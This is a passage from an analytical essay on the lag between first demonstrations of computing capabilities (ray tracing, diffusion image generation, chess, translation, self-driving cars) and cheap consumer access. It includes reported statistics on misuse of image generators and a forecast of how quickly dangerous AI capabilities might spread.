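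By then demand was also clear, and memory was getting cheaper. Sony's PlayStation, a games console with a 3D chip, had reached American homes in 1995, and in 1996 the PC game *Quake* gave players a reason to want a 3D card. By March 1998 more than 90 games supported 3Dfx's chips, according to 3Dfx Interactive's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), a document for investors.

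### How games paid for the chips

A chip is expensive to design but fairly cheap to copy, so its cost depends heavily on how many the company sells:

cost per chip = manufacturing cost + (design cost / number sold)

3Dfx Interactive reported operating losses totaling $19.9 million for 1995 and 1996, a rough measure of what it cost to develop and launch the Voodoo. Spread over the 2,000 cards that Pellucid sold, those losses would come to almost $10,000 per card. In 1997, 3Dfx's chip sales brought in about $42 million. If it charged about $100 per chipset, the target that Maher reports, it sold about 420,000 chipsets, and the earlier losses come to $47 per chipset.

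High sales then paid for the next design. 3Dfx fell behind its competitors and sold its assets to Nvidia at the end of 2000, but the market it had helped to create continued to fund faster chips every year or two.

The same chips were also good at training neural networks. Moving the corners of triangles and computing the output of a network's layer both involve multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics chip can do many of these multiplications at once. AlexNet, the image classifier mentioned earlier, was trained in 2012 on two Nvidia gaming cards. Nvidia later added circuits called tensor cores, designed for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. By the mid-2020s the company earned far more from data centres than from games.

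### Ray tracing follows light backwards

Rasterisation handles each triangle separately, so it cannot directly show one object reflected in another. Programmers approximate reflections and shadows with tricks such as precomputed images. Ray tracing calculates them from the paths that light takes. *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display* (Whitted, 1980) described the method behind most later versions.

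The program sends an imaginary ray from the viewer through each pixel and finds the first surface it hits. From that point it sends a ray towards each light source. If another object is in the way, the point is in that light's shadow. It also sends one ray in the direction of a mirror reflection and, if the surface is transparent, another through it. Wherever these rays hit something, the program repeats the process. The brightness at each point is:

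I = I_a + k_d Σ(N · L_j) + k_s S + k_t T

I_a is general background light. The second term adds up how directly each light source shines on the surface, where N is the direction the surface faces and L_j is the direction of light j. S is the light arriving from the mirror direction, and T is the light coming through the surface. The three k values measure how matt, shiny and transparent the surface is. To find S and T, the program must apply the same equation at the next surface, and so on.

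If every surface is both shiny and transparent, the number of rays doubles at each level. A program that follows five levels needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 rays per pixel, plus another 31 to check for shadows from a single light, or about 19 million rays for a 640 × 480 image. Any ray could hit any object, so the program has to search the whole scene for each one. Whitted's program spent 75% of its time on these searches in simple scenes and over 95% in complex ones.

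### Eighteen doublings, or twenty-seven

One of Whitted's images, which shows light bending through a transparent object, took 74 minutes to draw on a VAX-11/780 computer at 480 by 640 pixels. To draw it 60 times a second, a computer would have to be 74 × 60 × 60 = 266,400 times as fast, which is about 18 doublings. At one doubling every two years from 1980, that would take 36 years, until 2016. Whitted's other two images took 44 and 122 minutes, which would move the date about a year and a half earlier or later, respectively.

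The simple forecast looks very accurate, since consumer cards with ray-tracing circuits came out in 2018, but it is for a machine that costs as much as a VAX and draws as few pixels. The Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* gives a price of $120,000 to $160,000. The table assumes a $1,500 gaming PC in 2018 that draws 1920 × 1080 pixels.

| Change | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From 74 minutes to a sixtieth of a second | 266,400 | 18.0 |
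| From 640 × 480 to 1920 × 1080 pixels | 6.75 | 2.8 |
| From $140,000 to $1,500 | 93 | 6.5 |
| Total | 168 million | 27.3 |

At one doubling every two years, 27.3 doublings would take almost 55 years, until about 2035. Adjusting the prices for inflation would add about three years. The cards arrived after 38 years, so performance per dollar must have doubled at least once every 17 months on average. The true rate was probably higher, because the 2018 cards could handle much more complicated scenes than Whitted's.

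Special hardware explains part of the difference. In an example from Haines, who works for Nvidia, a main processor traced one path per pixel at about 5 frames a second, and a graphics chip did so at 120. That 24-fold gain equals 4.6 doublings, although the two chips may not have cost the same. Drawing a quarter of the pixels and filling in the rest with a neural network saves up to two more. Ordinary progress in computing and better software could roughly account for the remaining 20.7 doublings in 38 years, or one every 22 months.

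Whitted suggested in 1980 that dedicated processors could search for the surface each ray hits. The ray-tracing cores in Nvidia's 2018 cards do this by checking a ray against large boxes, then smaller boxes inside them, and finally individual triangles. The rest of the chip calculates the colours. Because the special cores speed up only the search, their benefit is limited. If searching takes 95% of the time, even an infinitely fast search makes the whole program only 20 times as fast.

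Software tuning also helped. Haines mentions a test image that took 30 seconds to render on a parallel computer called the Pixel Machine, and 16 seconds on the same machine a year later.

### Path tracing and noise removal

Whitted's method gives sharp reflections and hard-edged shadows, but it leaves out most of the light that bounces between matt surfaces, such as the red tint that a red wall gives to a white floor. Path tracing includes it. At every surface, the light leaving towards the viewer is:

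emitted light + the sum over all incoming directions of (incoming light × reflectivity × angle factor)

Light can arrive from infinitely many directions, so the program picks one at random, follows it to the next surface and repeats this until the path reaches a light or the program ends it. It averages many paths for each pixel. With too few paths, the image is covered in random speckles. Halving this noise takes four times as many paths.

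A clean image therefore needs a lot of computation. One of Haines's examples uses 2,048 paths per pixel, each with up to six steps. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, that is as many as 25 billion rays per frame, or 1.5 trillion a second at 60 frames a second. Nvidia rated its fastest gaming card of 2018 at about 10 billion rays a second, roughly 1/150 of that rate.

Noise removal made up for most of the shortfall. A program, often a neural network running on the tensor cores, estimates the clean image from a noisy one. If it can do this from 16 paths per pixel, the number of rays falls 128-fold, equivalent to seven doublings. However, the estimate can blur fine detail. Rated speeds also overstated real performance. Haines shows a film scene with thousands of small lights that ran at only about 7 frames a second, with 16 rays per pixel and a single bounce. Noise removal does not help with Whitted's images,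 because his basic method uses no random paths.

The first path-traced games were therefore simple ones. In 2019, Nvidia released a path-traced version of *Quake II*, a game from 1997. It worked partly because the game's objects had few triangles and the programmers limited the kinds of light path it traced. *Cyberpunk 2077*, a large modern game, got a path-traced mode in 2023.

The lag for ray tracing depends on the level of performance chosen, as it did for chess. In March 2018 Nvidia used four water-cooled graphics chips to ray-trace a *Star Wars* scene in real time. A single professional card could soon run the same demonstration, and gaming cards with the same kind of circuits went on sale that autumn. Measured from this demonstration, the lag to consumer hardware was probably less than a year or two. Ray tracing had taken the preceding 36 years or more to become fast enough for a real-time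 demonstration.

### Ray tracing in 2025 and 2026

Some big-budget games, such as *Doom: The Dark Ages*, released in May 2025, no longer run without ray-tracing hardware. Requiring this hardware saves developers from preparing a second set of lighting for older cards. Artists can also see lighting changes almost at once instead of waiting minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Ray Tracing From the 1980's to Today*.

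Neural networks now produce most of the pixels in the most demanding games. With the cards that Nvidia launched in January 2025, a game can draw a quarter of the pixels in one frame, and a network can fill in the rest and generate up to three more frames. The game then calculates as few as one pixel in 16 in the usual way. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a version that generates up to five extra frames, which reduces the share to one in 24.

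These figures overstate the gain in performance. Generated frames make motion look smoother but do not reflect the player's latest input. A game that shows 240 frames a second but calculates only 60 still reacts like a 60-frame game, or slightly more slowly. By a strict fixed standard, most home computers are still too slow to path-trace a complex modern scene at high resolution without such techniques.

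### Would it have happened without games?

The early simulators suggest that a small market can keep a technology expensive for a long time. Twenty-four years after NASA's first machine, airlines and armed forces were still paying millions for simulators. The comparison is imperfect because the later simulators produced much better pictures than NASA's did in 1964.

Simulators eventually got cheaper because they could use hardware whose development other customers had paid for. Zyda and colleagues used a workstation that SGI sold for many kinds of work. In 1997, 3Dfx set up a separate company, Quantum3D, to sell boards with 3Dfx game chips to professional simulation customers. Demand for flight simulators mattered less once gamers had paid for a chip that could run them. Chess did not need a mass market for special hardware either, because PCs replaced Deep Blue's chips.

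A dangerous AI capability would be in a similar position. Very few people want to attack a power company, but a model that could help them do it would run on the same chips as a model that writes letters or a game that draws reflections. The lack of a mass market for attacks would therefore do little to slow the fall in computing costs. That lack could matter more for equipment with few other uses, because no larger group of buyers is paying to make it cheaper.

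Special chips may also matter more in future than they did for chess or early dictation. Real-Time Rendering's *RT in 2023* (2023) cites a forecast that the performance of general-purpose processors on standard tests will not double before 2038. Today's AI models can use graphics or AI chips, but if the forecast is right, a capability that cannot use them will get cheaper much more slowly than the older cases suggest.

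## Image generation: how one public release ended the lag

By 2022 millions of homes had a gaming graphics card, and many of those cards could run an image generator. In August of that year the start-up Stability AI released one that anyone could download. This came 19 months after OpenAI first showed a similar program, whereas computer chess took 12 years to get from Deep Blue to a phone.

The fixed standard here is a program that draws a recognisable picture of whatever a user describes in ordinary words, including odd combinations that no one has photographed. OpenAI's DALL-E met this standard in January 2021. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of AI systems, DALL-E had 12 billion parameters and learned from 250 million captioned pictures. OpenAI published samples but never let the public use the model. Its successor, DALL-E 2, drew much sharper pictures, but at first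 people had to join a waiting list to use it.

| Event | Date | Months after DALL-E | Months after DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shows DALL-E | January 2021 | – | – |
| OpenAI offers DALL-E 2 to selected users | April 2022 | 15 | – |
| Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 19½ | 4½ |
| OpenAI drops the waiting list for DALL-E 2 | September 2022 | 21 | 6 |
| An iPhone app runs Stable Diffusion on the phone itself | November 2022 | 22 | 7 |

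Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that Stable Diffusion was similar to DALL-E 2, except that "they released the whole thing". People could run their own copy of it a month before OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. In machine translation, a free website was available years before people could run a translation model themselves.

The 19½ months may slightly overstate the lag. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the method behind Stable Diffusion, and in spring 2022 the team published the weights of an earlier text-to-image model. That model scored 12.6 on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. This was close to the 12.2 of GLIDE, an OpenAI model four times its size, while the original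 DALL-E had scored about 28. Someone who could work with research code therefore waited only about 15 months, though FID doesn't directly measure whether a picture matches its description.

The lag is much longer if measured from 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks. One network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Stable Diffusion came just over eight years later. But the 2014 networks made small, blurry pictures and could not work from a text description. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, describes how researchers later trained such networks on captioned pictures. Even then, the networks worked best on narrow subjects such as faces. Like the 52 years in chess, the eight years mostly measure how long researchers took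 to reach the bar.

### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To train one, a program takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy picture = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The program picks a different mixture each time, from almost clean (*a* near 1) to almost pure noise (*a* near 0). The network takes the noisy picture and the noise level as input and predicts the noise, ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise.

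Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the noise at that pixel is 1.0, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network guesses the noise correctly, the program can recover the original brightness by calculating (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. To guess the noise, the network has to use the surrounding pixels as well as the pixel itself, so it must learn what pictures usually look like.

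To draw something new, the program starts with nothing but noise:

1. The network guesses how much of the current picture is noise.
2. The program removes some of that noise.
3. It repeats this, typically between 25 and 1,000 times, until the picture is clean.

Removing all the noise at once would produce a blurry image, because the model's first guess is an average over many possible pictures. The model therefore removes it over several steps, forming the rough layout first and then the details.

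Text steers the process. A second network turns the description into lists of numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. Many programs also exaggerate the effect of the text. The network guesses the noise twice, once with the description and once without, and the program combines the guesses:

guess used = guess without text + s × (guess with text − guess without text)

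If s is 1, this is the guess with text. A larger s makes the picture follow the description more closely but makes the pictures somewhat less varied. Setting s to 1.5 improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' model from 23.3 to 12.6, with no further training.

### Drawing in a smaller space

Early diffusion models worked on every pixel at every step. Training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip. Generating 50,000 pictures on a newer chip, the A100, took about five days, or some nine seconds per picture.

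Most of the data in a digital picture describes fine detail that people barely notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained one network to compress and restore pictures, and had the diffusion model work only on the compressed version. A 512 × 512 pixel picture contains 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Stable Diffusion compresses it to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 in total, which is 48 times fewer. The network restores the full picture only once, after the diffusion model finishes.

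Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking each side of the picture by factors from 1 to 32. Models using a factor of 1 or 2 learned slowly, and a factor of 32 lost too much detail. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After the same number of training steps, a model using a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than one working on pixels.

Speed improved far less than the amount of data shrank. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, using a factor of 4 and networks of the same size, the compressed models trained about three times as fast as the pixel model and generated 512-pixel pictures about five times as fast.

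For home users, memory mattered at least as much as speed. DALL-E's 12 billion parameters would need 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about as much as the most expensive gaming cards had. Google later scaled up a similar design to 20 billion parameters, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025). Stable Diffusion had about one billion. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, it ran in under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and generated an image in a few seconds. By the public release it needed 6.9 gigabytes, which many gaming cards had.

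### Six hundred thousand dollars, or nothing

Stability AI said it had trained the model "over the last month" on a cluster of 4,000 A100 chips. Running the whole cluster for a month would total almost 3 million chip-hours, but the model's documentation lists only 150,000, so other work must have taken up most of the cluster. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the training cost at $600,000.

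If nobody had published a model and training costs had fallen tenfold a year, someone with $1,000 would have had to wait 2.8 years to train an equivalent one. A later experiment suggests this estimate is about right. In July 2024 Vikash Sehwag and colleagues reported training an image generator for $1,890, with an FID of 12.7. They used 1/118 as much computing as Stable Diffusion had, a fall of about twelvefold a year.

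But they also had help from earlier releases. They reused published networks for compressing pictures and processing text, and trained partly on pictures made by other image generators. The $1,890 also excludes the cost of the experiments that led to the final recipe. If every developer had kept its models closed, a hobbyist would probably have waited longer than two years.

After the release, people who only wanted to use the model had to pay only for running it, and many already owned a suitable computer. Thousands of companies could have afforded the $600,000 it took to train. OpenAI's decision to keep DALL-E 2 on its own servers delayed people from running a similar model on their own computers by at most four and a half months.

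### From a minute to half a second

The first iPhone app to run Stable Diffusion, Draw Things, took about a minute per picture. In February 2023 the chip company Qualcomm ran the model on an Android phone in under 15 seconds, partly by storing each parameter in 8 bits.

Developers next reduced the number of steps through distillation, which trains a network to remove in one step the noise that another network removes in several. In November 2023 Stability AI released SDXL Turbo, which could generate a picture in a single step, although its pictures were less varied and sometimes less detailed. Around the same time, Google researchers got a small diffusion model to generate a 512-pixel picture on a phone in about half a second. The time to generate a picture on a phone had fallen roughly a hundredfold in little more than a year, though the comparison is inexact because the phones and models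 differ.

Mass use came later, through a service. OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, and more than 130 million people used it in the first week. That was 50 months after DALL-E and 31 months after anyone with a good graphics card could first do much the same at home.

### A filter that users control

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety filter that was on by default and said users could "readily" adjust it. The licence made users responsible for using the model lawfully and ethically. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from drawing public figures. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2's filters on its own servers, where users could not change them.

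The companies behind the model could not undo its release. In November 2022 Stability AI published a second version, after removing more of the sexual images from the training data, but nobody had to switch to it. In August 2024 Runway, which had helped develop the first version, deleted the copy it hosted, but other people had already posted copies elsewhere.

### Abuse within ten months

Image generation is one of the few cases where researchers can observe how soon harm followed a capability. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, began monitoring AI-generated images of such abuse in early 2023, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). By the end of June, ten months after the release of Stable Diffusion, it had confirmed these images on seven web pages. The true lag was probably shorter, since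 the charity had only just started looking.

In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month, and judged 2,978 of them to be illegal child sexual abuse material. It also warned that offenders could make such images offline, where nobody could detect them.

Of its more recent figures, the total for images and videos comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the number of videos from Internet Watch Foundation (2026), the number of reports from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the latest count of images from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

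| AI-generated material found | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 |
| Videos only | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| Images only | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |

In early 2026, the foundation was therefore finding images at almost three times the average rate for 2025. But if it counted the same way each year, the table implies that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. A few collections can change the total a lot. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

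These counts include only what analysts found, and nobody knows how much they missed. They also don't show which tools the offenders used. Private copies are only part of the problem, since the foundation also found such material on AI companion sites in 2025.

Children are reporting more fake images of themselves too. A UK service that helps them get sexual images removed received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

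### Three million images from one service

The largest measured burst of sexualised images came from a company's own service. On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav.

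From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) gave a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

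The CCDH's definition was broad enough to include pictures of people in swimwear. The CCDH also did not look at users' requests or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, so the 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate can't be compared with the Internet Watch Foundation's figure, which covers only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse.

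Even so, The New York Times found that the number of sexualised images Grok made in a few days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. People had been able to misuse private copies for more than three years, but they needed a suitable computer, some technical skill and somewhere to post the results. Grok's users needed only an account, and their pictures appeared on a network with hundreds of millions of users. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, said in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that earlier tools had never been so widely distributed or so easy to use.

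The harm through Grok was also much easier to measure and interrupt. Researchers could count the pictures because Grok posted them publicly. X could restrict the feature for everyone at once, and did so within 16 days. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries banned Grok. Regulators had a single company to investigate, but that process is slow. Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

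Nobody can make a similar count for private copies. Stability AI's roughly 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day in August 2022, about four times Grok's daily output in the period the CCDH studied. Nearly all of those images may have been harmless, but a fairly small group can produce that many. Private copies could have caused more harm in total than Grok did, and researchers would be unable to tell.

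A provider's control over a service therefore reduces harm only if the provider uses it. When misuse takes no skill and the damage grows with the number of people doing it, a careless provider with a huge audience can do more harm in a week than published weights do. Published weights matter more when a few determined people can do most of the damage, because they will put up with the inconvenience of running a private copy.

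### What else the weights made possible

Defenders of the release argue that most of the benefit came from public weights too. In research, the evidence for this is good. *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a later version of Stable Diffusion, cites a study that used latent diffusion to reconstruct what people were looking at from brain scans, and another that used diffusion models to design software interfaces. It also cites a method that controls a picture's composition with an outline or a pose by attaching extra layers to the original network. An outsider couldn't have done that through a service that returned only finished pictures. The $1,890 training run also depended on published networks.

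The argument is weaker for creative work. Everypixel, a company that runs a stock-image search engine, estimated in August 2023 that about 80% of the 15 billion AI images made by then came from tools based on Stable Diffusion. The estimate is rough, and it includes images made on websites where a company ran the model for its customers. Since then, ChatGPT, a closed service, has let far more people make pictures than home graphics cards ever did.

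Restricting access to researchers might have preserved much of the scientific benefit. Stability AI offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022, according to ActuIA. It released them to everyone 12 days later, too soon to show how much research restricted access would have supported.

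## What five cases can and cannot predict

The table compares the five cases on the four steps from consumer computer to mass use. Each lag starts at the first demonstration of the bar in the first column.

| Case and fixed bar | First demonstration | Consumer computer | Free service | Private copy | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beating the world champion | May 1997 | 9½ years | No date | 9½ years | No date |
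| Speech: transcribing phone calls as well as professionals | 2016 | Almost at once | No date | About 6 years | No date |
| Translation: Google's first neural system | November 2016 | 19 months | At once | 19 months | At once |
| Graphics: speed of SGI's RealityEngine | 1993 | About 6 years | No date | About 6 years | No date |
| Images: drawing whatever a user describes | January 2021 | 19½ months | 21 months | 19½ months | 50 months |

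Some of these entries apply a loose standard. Chess took 12 years to reach a phone, and Meta's public translation model came four years after Google's offline packs. For graphics, having a private copy means only owning the graphics card.

### Thirty years, twenty or fifteen

Several writers have proposed general rules for how long computing technologies take to spread. In 2013 the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the typical time from first laboratory prototype to commercial ubiquity at 30 years, according to The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag*. Buxton (2008), in *The Long Nose of Innovation*, called 20 years typical and 30 not unusual. The "long nose" is the period when researchers and companies refine an idea before the public notices it, and Buxton thinks most of the work of innovation happens then.

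The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) charts the path from research to billion-dollar industries and gives two estimates of how long it takes. One passage puts the time from initial research to commercial success at 10 years or more, and more often 15. Another describes the time from first concept to successful market as "measured in decades" for every technology on the chart. The Council's examples fit the second estimate better. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s and led to a successful product for continuous speech in 1997. Methods of shading 3D images date from the 1960s and reached consumers in the 1990s.

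These rules are not independent findings, because Buxton relied on the Council's charts, and both Buxton and Lee used the computer mouse as an example. Sources also disagree about how long the mouse took. *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes Lee's dates of 1963 for the prototype and 1995 for its final triumph with Windows 95, a lag of 32 years. Buxton started in 1965 and got 30 years. Naked Capitalism (2013) got 16 years by counting from a demonstration in 1968 to Apple's Macintosh in 1984.

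All three rules start from early research or a prototype, however weak, so a fair test has to do the same.

| Case | Early prototype | Wide availability | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Bernstein's program, 1957 | Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | 52 |
| Speech recognition | AUDREY, 1952 | Nuance's free phone app, 2009 | 57 |
| Machine translation | Georgetown–IBM demonstration, 1954 | Babel Fish website, 1997 | 43 |
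| Real-time graphics | NASA's simulator, 1964 | 3Dfx Voodoo card, 1996 | 32 |
| Image generation | Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | ChatGPT's image generator, 2025 | 11 |

Only graphics comes close to 30 years. But a defender of Lee's rule could date speech recognition from Harpy in 1976 (33 years) and translation from the Air Force's use of SYSTRAN in 1970 (27 years). Even chess fits if we count from 1977, when a computer first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game. Because the rule allows this much choice of starting date, it is hard to refute and not much help in forecasting.

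Image generation developed faster than either Lee's rule or Buxton's predicts. Buxton also claimed that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years is already at least ten years old. In 2012 nobody had invented generative adversarial networks, but by 2022 people were generating images at home. The claim holds only if "technology" means neural networks in general.

The National Research Council's estimate of 10 to 15 years to commercial success fits image generation best, if mass use counts as success. It fits the other cases badly, partly because revenue is a poor measure of things people get for free. The strongest chess engine is free, and so was Google Translate when it had 500 million users. Speech recognition did eventually produce a large company, Nuance, which the Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) lists with revenue of $1.3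 billion, roughly four decades after the research began.

### A forecast from five lags

The private-copy column is the most relevant to misuse, and it has a figure for every case. In years, the lags are 9.5, 6, 1.6, 6 and 1.6. Suppose the next capability comes from the same distribution as these five. We can then calculate an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next lag four times out of five. Because lags vary by multiples, the calculation uses logarithms:

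1. Take the natural logarithm of each lag. This gives 2.25, 1.79, 0.47, 1.79 and 0.47.
2. Average them, which gives 1.355, and undo the logarithm: e^1.355 = 3.9 years. This is the geometric mean.
3. Find the standard deviation of the logarithms, which is 0.83. A typical case therefore differs from the mean by a factor of about e^0.83 = 2.3.
4. Multiply 0.83 by 1.68 to get 1.39. The 1.68 is 1.53, the value from Student's t-distribution for an 80% range and five cases, times √(1 + 1/5), which allows for error in the mean itself.
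5. Undo the logarithm again: e^1.39 = 4.0. Divide 3.9 by this factor for the bottom of the range and multiply by it for the top.

The interval is wide, from about 1 year to about 16, and it depends heavily on which bars we choose. Ray tracing took 38 years to go from Whitted's first images to gaming cards, and Stable Diffusion came only 4½ months after DALL-E 2. If we use these two lags for graphics and images instead, the geometric mean rises only slightly, to 4.2 years, but the interval widens to between under three months and about 80 years.

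The 38-year figure should probably not count, because Whitted never demonstrated ray tracing in real time. But someone collecting cases in a hurry could easily include it, and the resulting forecast would be almost useless in practice.

One important case already falls outside the narrower interval. AISI estimates that downloadable models trail the frontier at hacking by four to seven months, which is below the interval's lower bound even though some of those models need rented servers. One miss does not refute an 80% interval, but there are reasons to expect more.

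### Why the true range is wider

All five cases are in the sample because they became cheap. In a reply to Lee, Kevin Drum of Mother Jones (2016) objected that we remember the inventions that succeeded and forget the many hyped ones that failed. The National Research Council's charts have the same problem. In its 2012 report, the council calls its chart "of necessity incomplete and symbolic" and says that it picked prominent examples. A capability that is still expensive after 40 years has no final lag to include, so the average lag in such a sample is too short.

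A second bias comes from when the table was written. A capability first shown in 2021 can appear in a 2026 table only if it spread in under six years, so slower ones from that year are still missing. Recent lags would therefore look short even if capabilities were spreading no faster than in the 1990s.

Conditions probably had changed, though, because Stable Diffusion, unlike Deep Blue, could use chips that people already owned, and its developers could build on years of published research into neural networks. If the next capability can also use existing hardware and methods, an average that includes chess will overestimate its lag. This error is in the opposite direction from the first two, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

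The five cases also overlap, so they contain less information than five independent cases would. Statistical translation used methods from speech recognition, image generators ran on chips whose development was funded by sales to gamers, and three of the five lags involved neural networks. If the five cases contained only as much information as three independent cases with the same spread, the interval would widen from 1–16 years to roughly 8 months–24 years.

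### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful addition because they spread slowly. In October 2005 a Stanford University car won a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert with nobody on board. In 2013 Lee tested the 30-year rule by forecasting from this race that commercial self-driving cars would arrive in the 2020s and become widespread in the 2030s.

The first half came true, at least for taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and was giving over half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That month, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa can now hail one with an app.

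It is too early to judge the second half. Half a million rides a week is about one for every 700 Americans. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in the year to September. If the national total grew at that rate, it would reach 50 million a week in early 2038. That would be wide adoption by most standards, so Lee's forecast could still turn out right.

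Waymo controls its driverless service, and nobody can yet buy an equivalent system to run privately. In October 2026, Tesla was putting every Cybercab, its car built for driverless use, into its own taxi fleet, though it planned to deliver a small number to customers by the end of the year (Potter, *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*). Some owners of Tesla's ordinary cars use its self-driving software for 95% of their trips, but the driver is still responsible at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026).

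For self-driving cars, the lag from the desert race to a private copy is 21 years so far, which is outside the 1–16 year interval. Adding 21 years as a sixth case raises the geometric mean to 5.1 years and widens the interval to about 1 to 26 years. Even that is too short, because 21 years is only a minimum. However, driving an empty desert course is much easier than driving on city streets. The lag from the Phoenix service is six years so far, well inside the original interval. Most of the 21 years went into making the cars good enough, as with the 52 years in chess.

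Self-driving cars are also slow by the Council's measure. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, some of it from internet services, and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have to earn about $38 a ride to bring in a billion dollars a year, but its average trip in California is only 4.25 miles. It has probably not reached that mark 21 years after the race, let alone within 15 years of the first research.

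Rare events explain much of the delay in self-driving cars. The NESS (2021), a sceptics' group, observed that the cars had amazing capabilities but struggled as circumstances became more unusual, and thought the last part might take another decade. The Computer History Museum points out that vehicles could steer themselves at sea, in the air and on Mars before they could do so on roads, where children may dart out. Because a driving error can kill someone, rare failures are harder to accept in driving than in translation, where a clumsy result wastes a few seconds.

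A robotaxi company also needs many things that do not get cheaper when computer chips do. Waymo has to buy, clean and charge its cars. In California, its remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, and 48% of the miles its cars drove had no passenger. Robotaxi companies also need permission from regulators. Three were waiting for it in London in mid-2026, according to *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026).

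A forecaster in 2005 would have had to choose whether to base predictions about self-driving cars on past progress in computing or in transport. Both reference classes were reasonable, but they implied very different dates. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2021), traced a failed forecast to this choice. He had long contrasted rapid progress in computing with stagnation in transport, and took the successful desert trials as a sign that computing had finally changed transport.

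### Conditions that changed the lag

The causes of each lag are more useful than its length, because we can check whether they apply to a new capability.

| Condition | Where it shortened the lag | Where it lengthened the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed at first | Image generators ran on gaming cards | Deep Blue had 480 special chips |
| Willingness to release | Stability AI published its model's weights | OpenAI never let the public use DALL-E |
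| Reliability needed | A rough translation was better than none | Dictation had to beat typing, and driverless cars must rarely crash |
| Buyers for the hardware | Millions of gamers paid for 3D chips | Few customers bought flight simulators |
| Needs beyond computing | A player can use a chess move at once | Robotaxis need cars, staff and permits |

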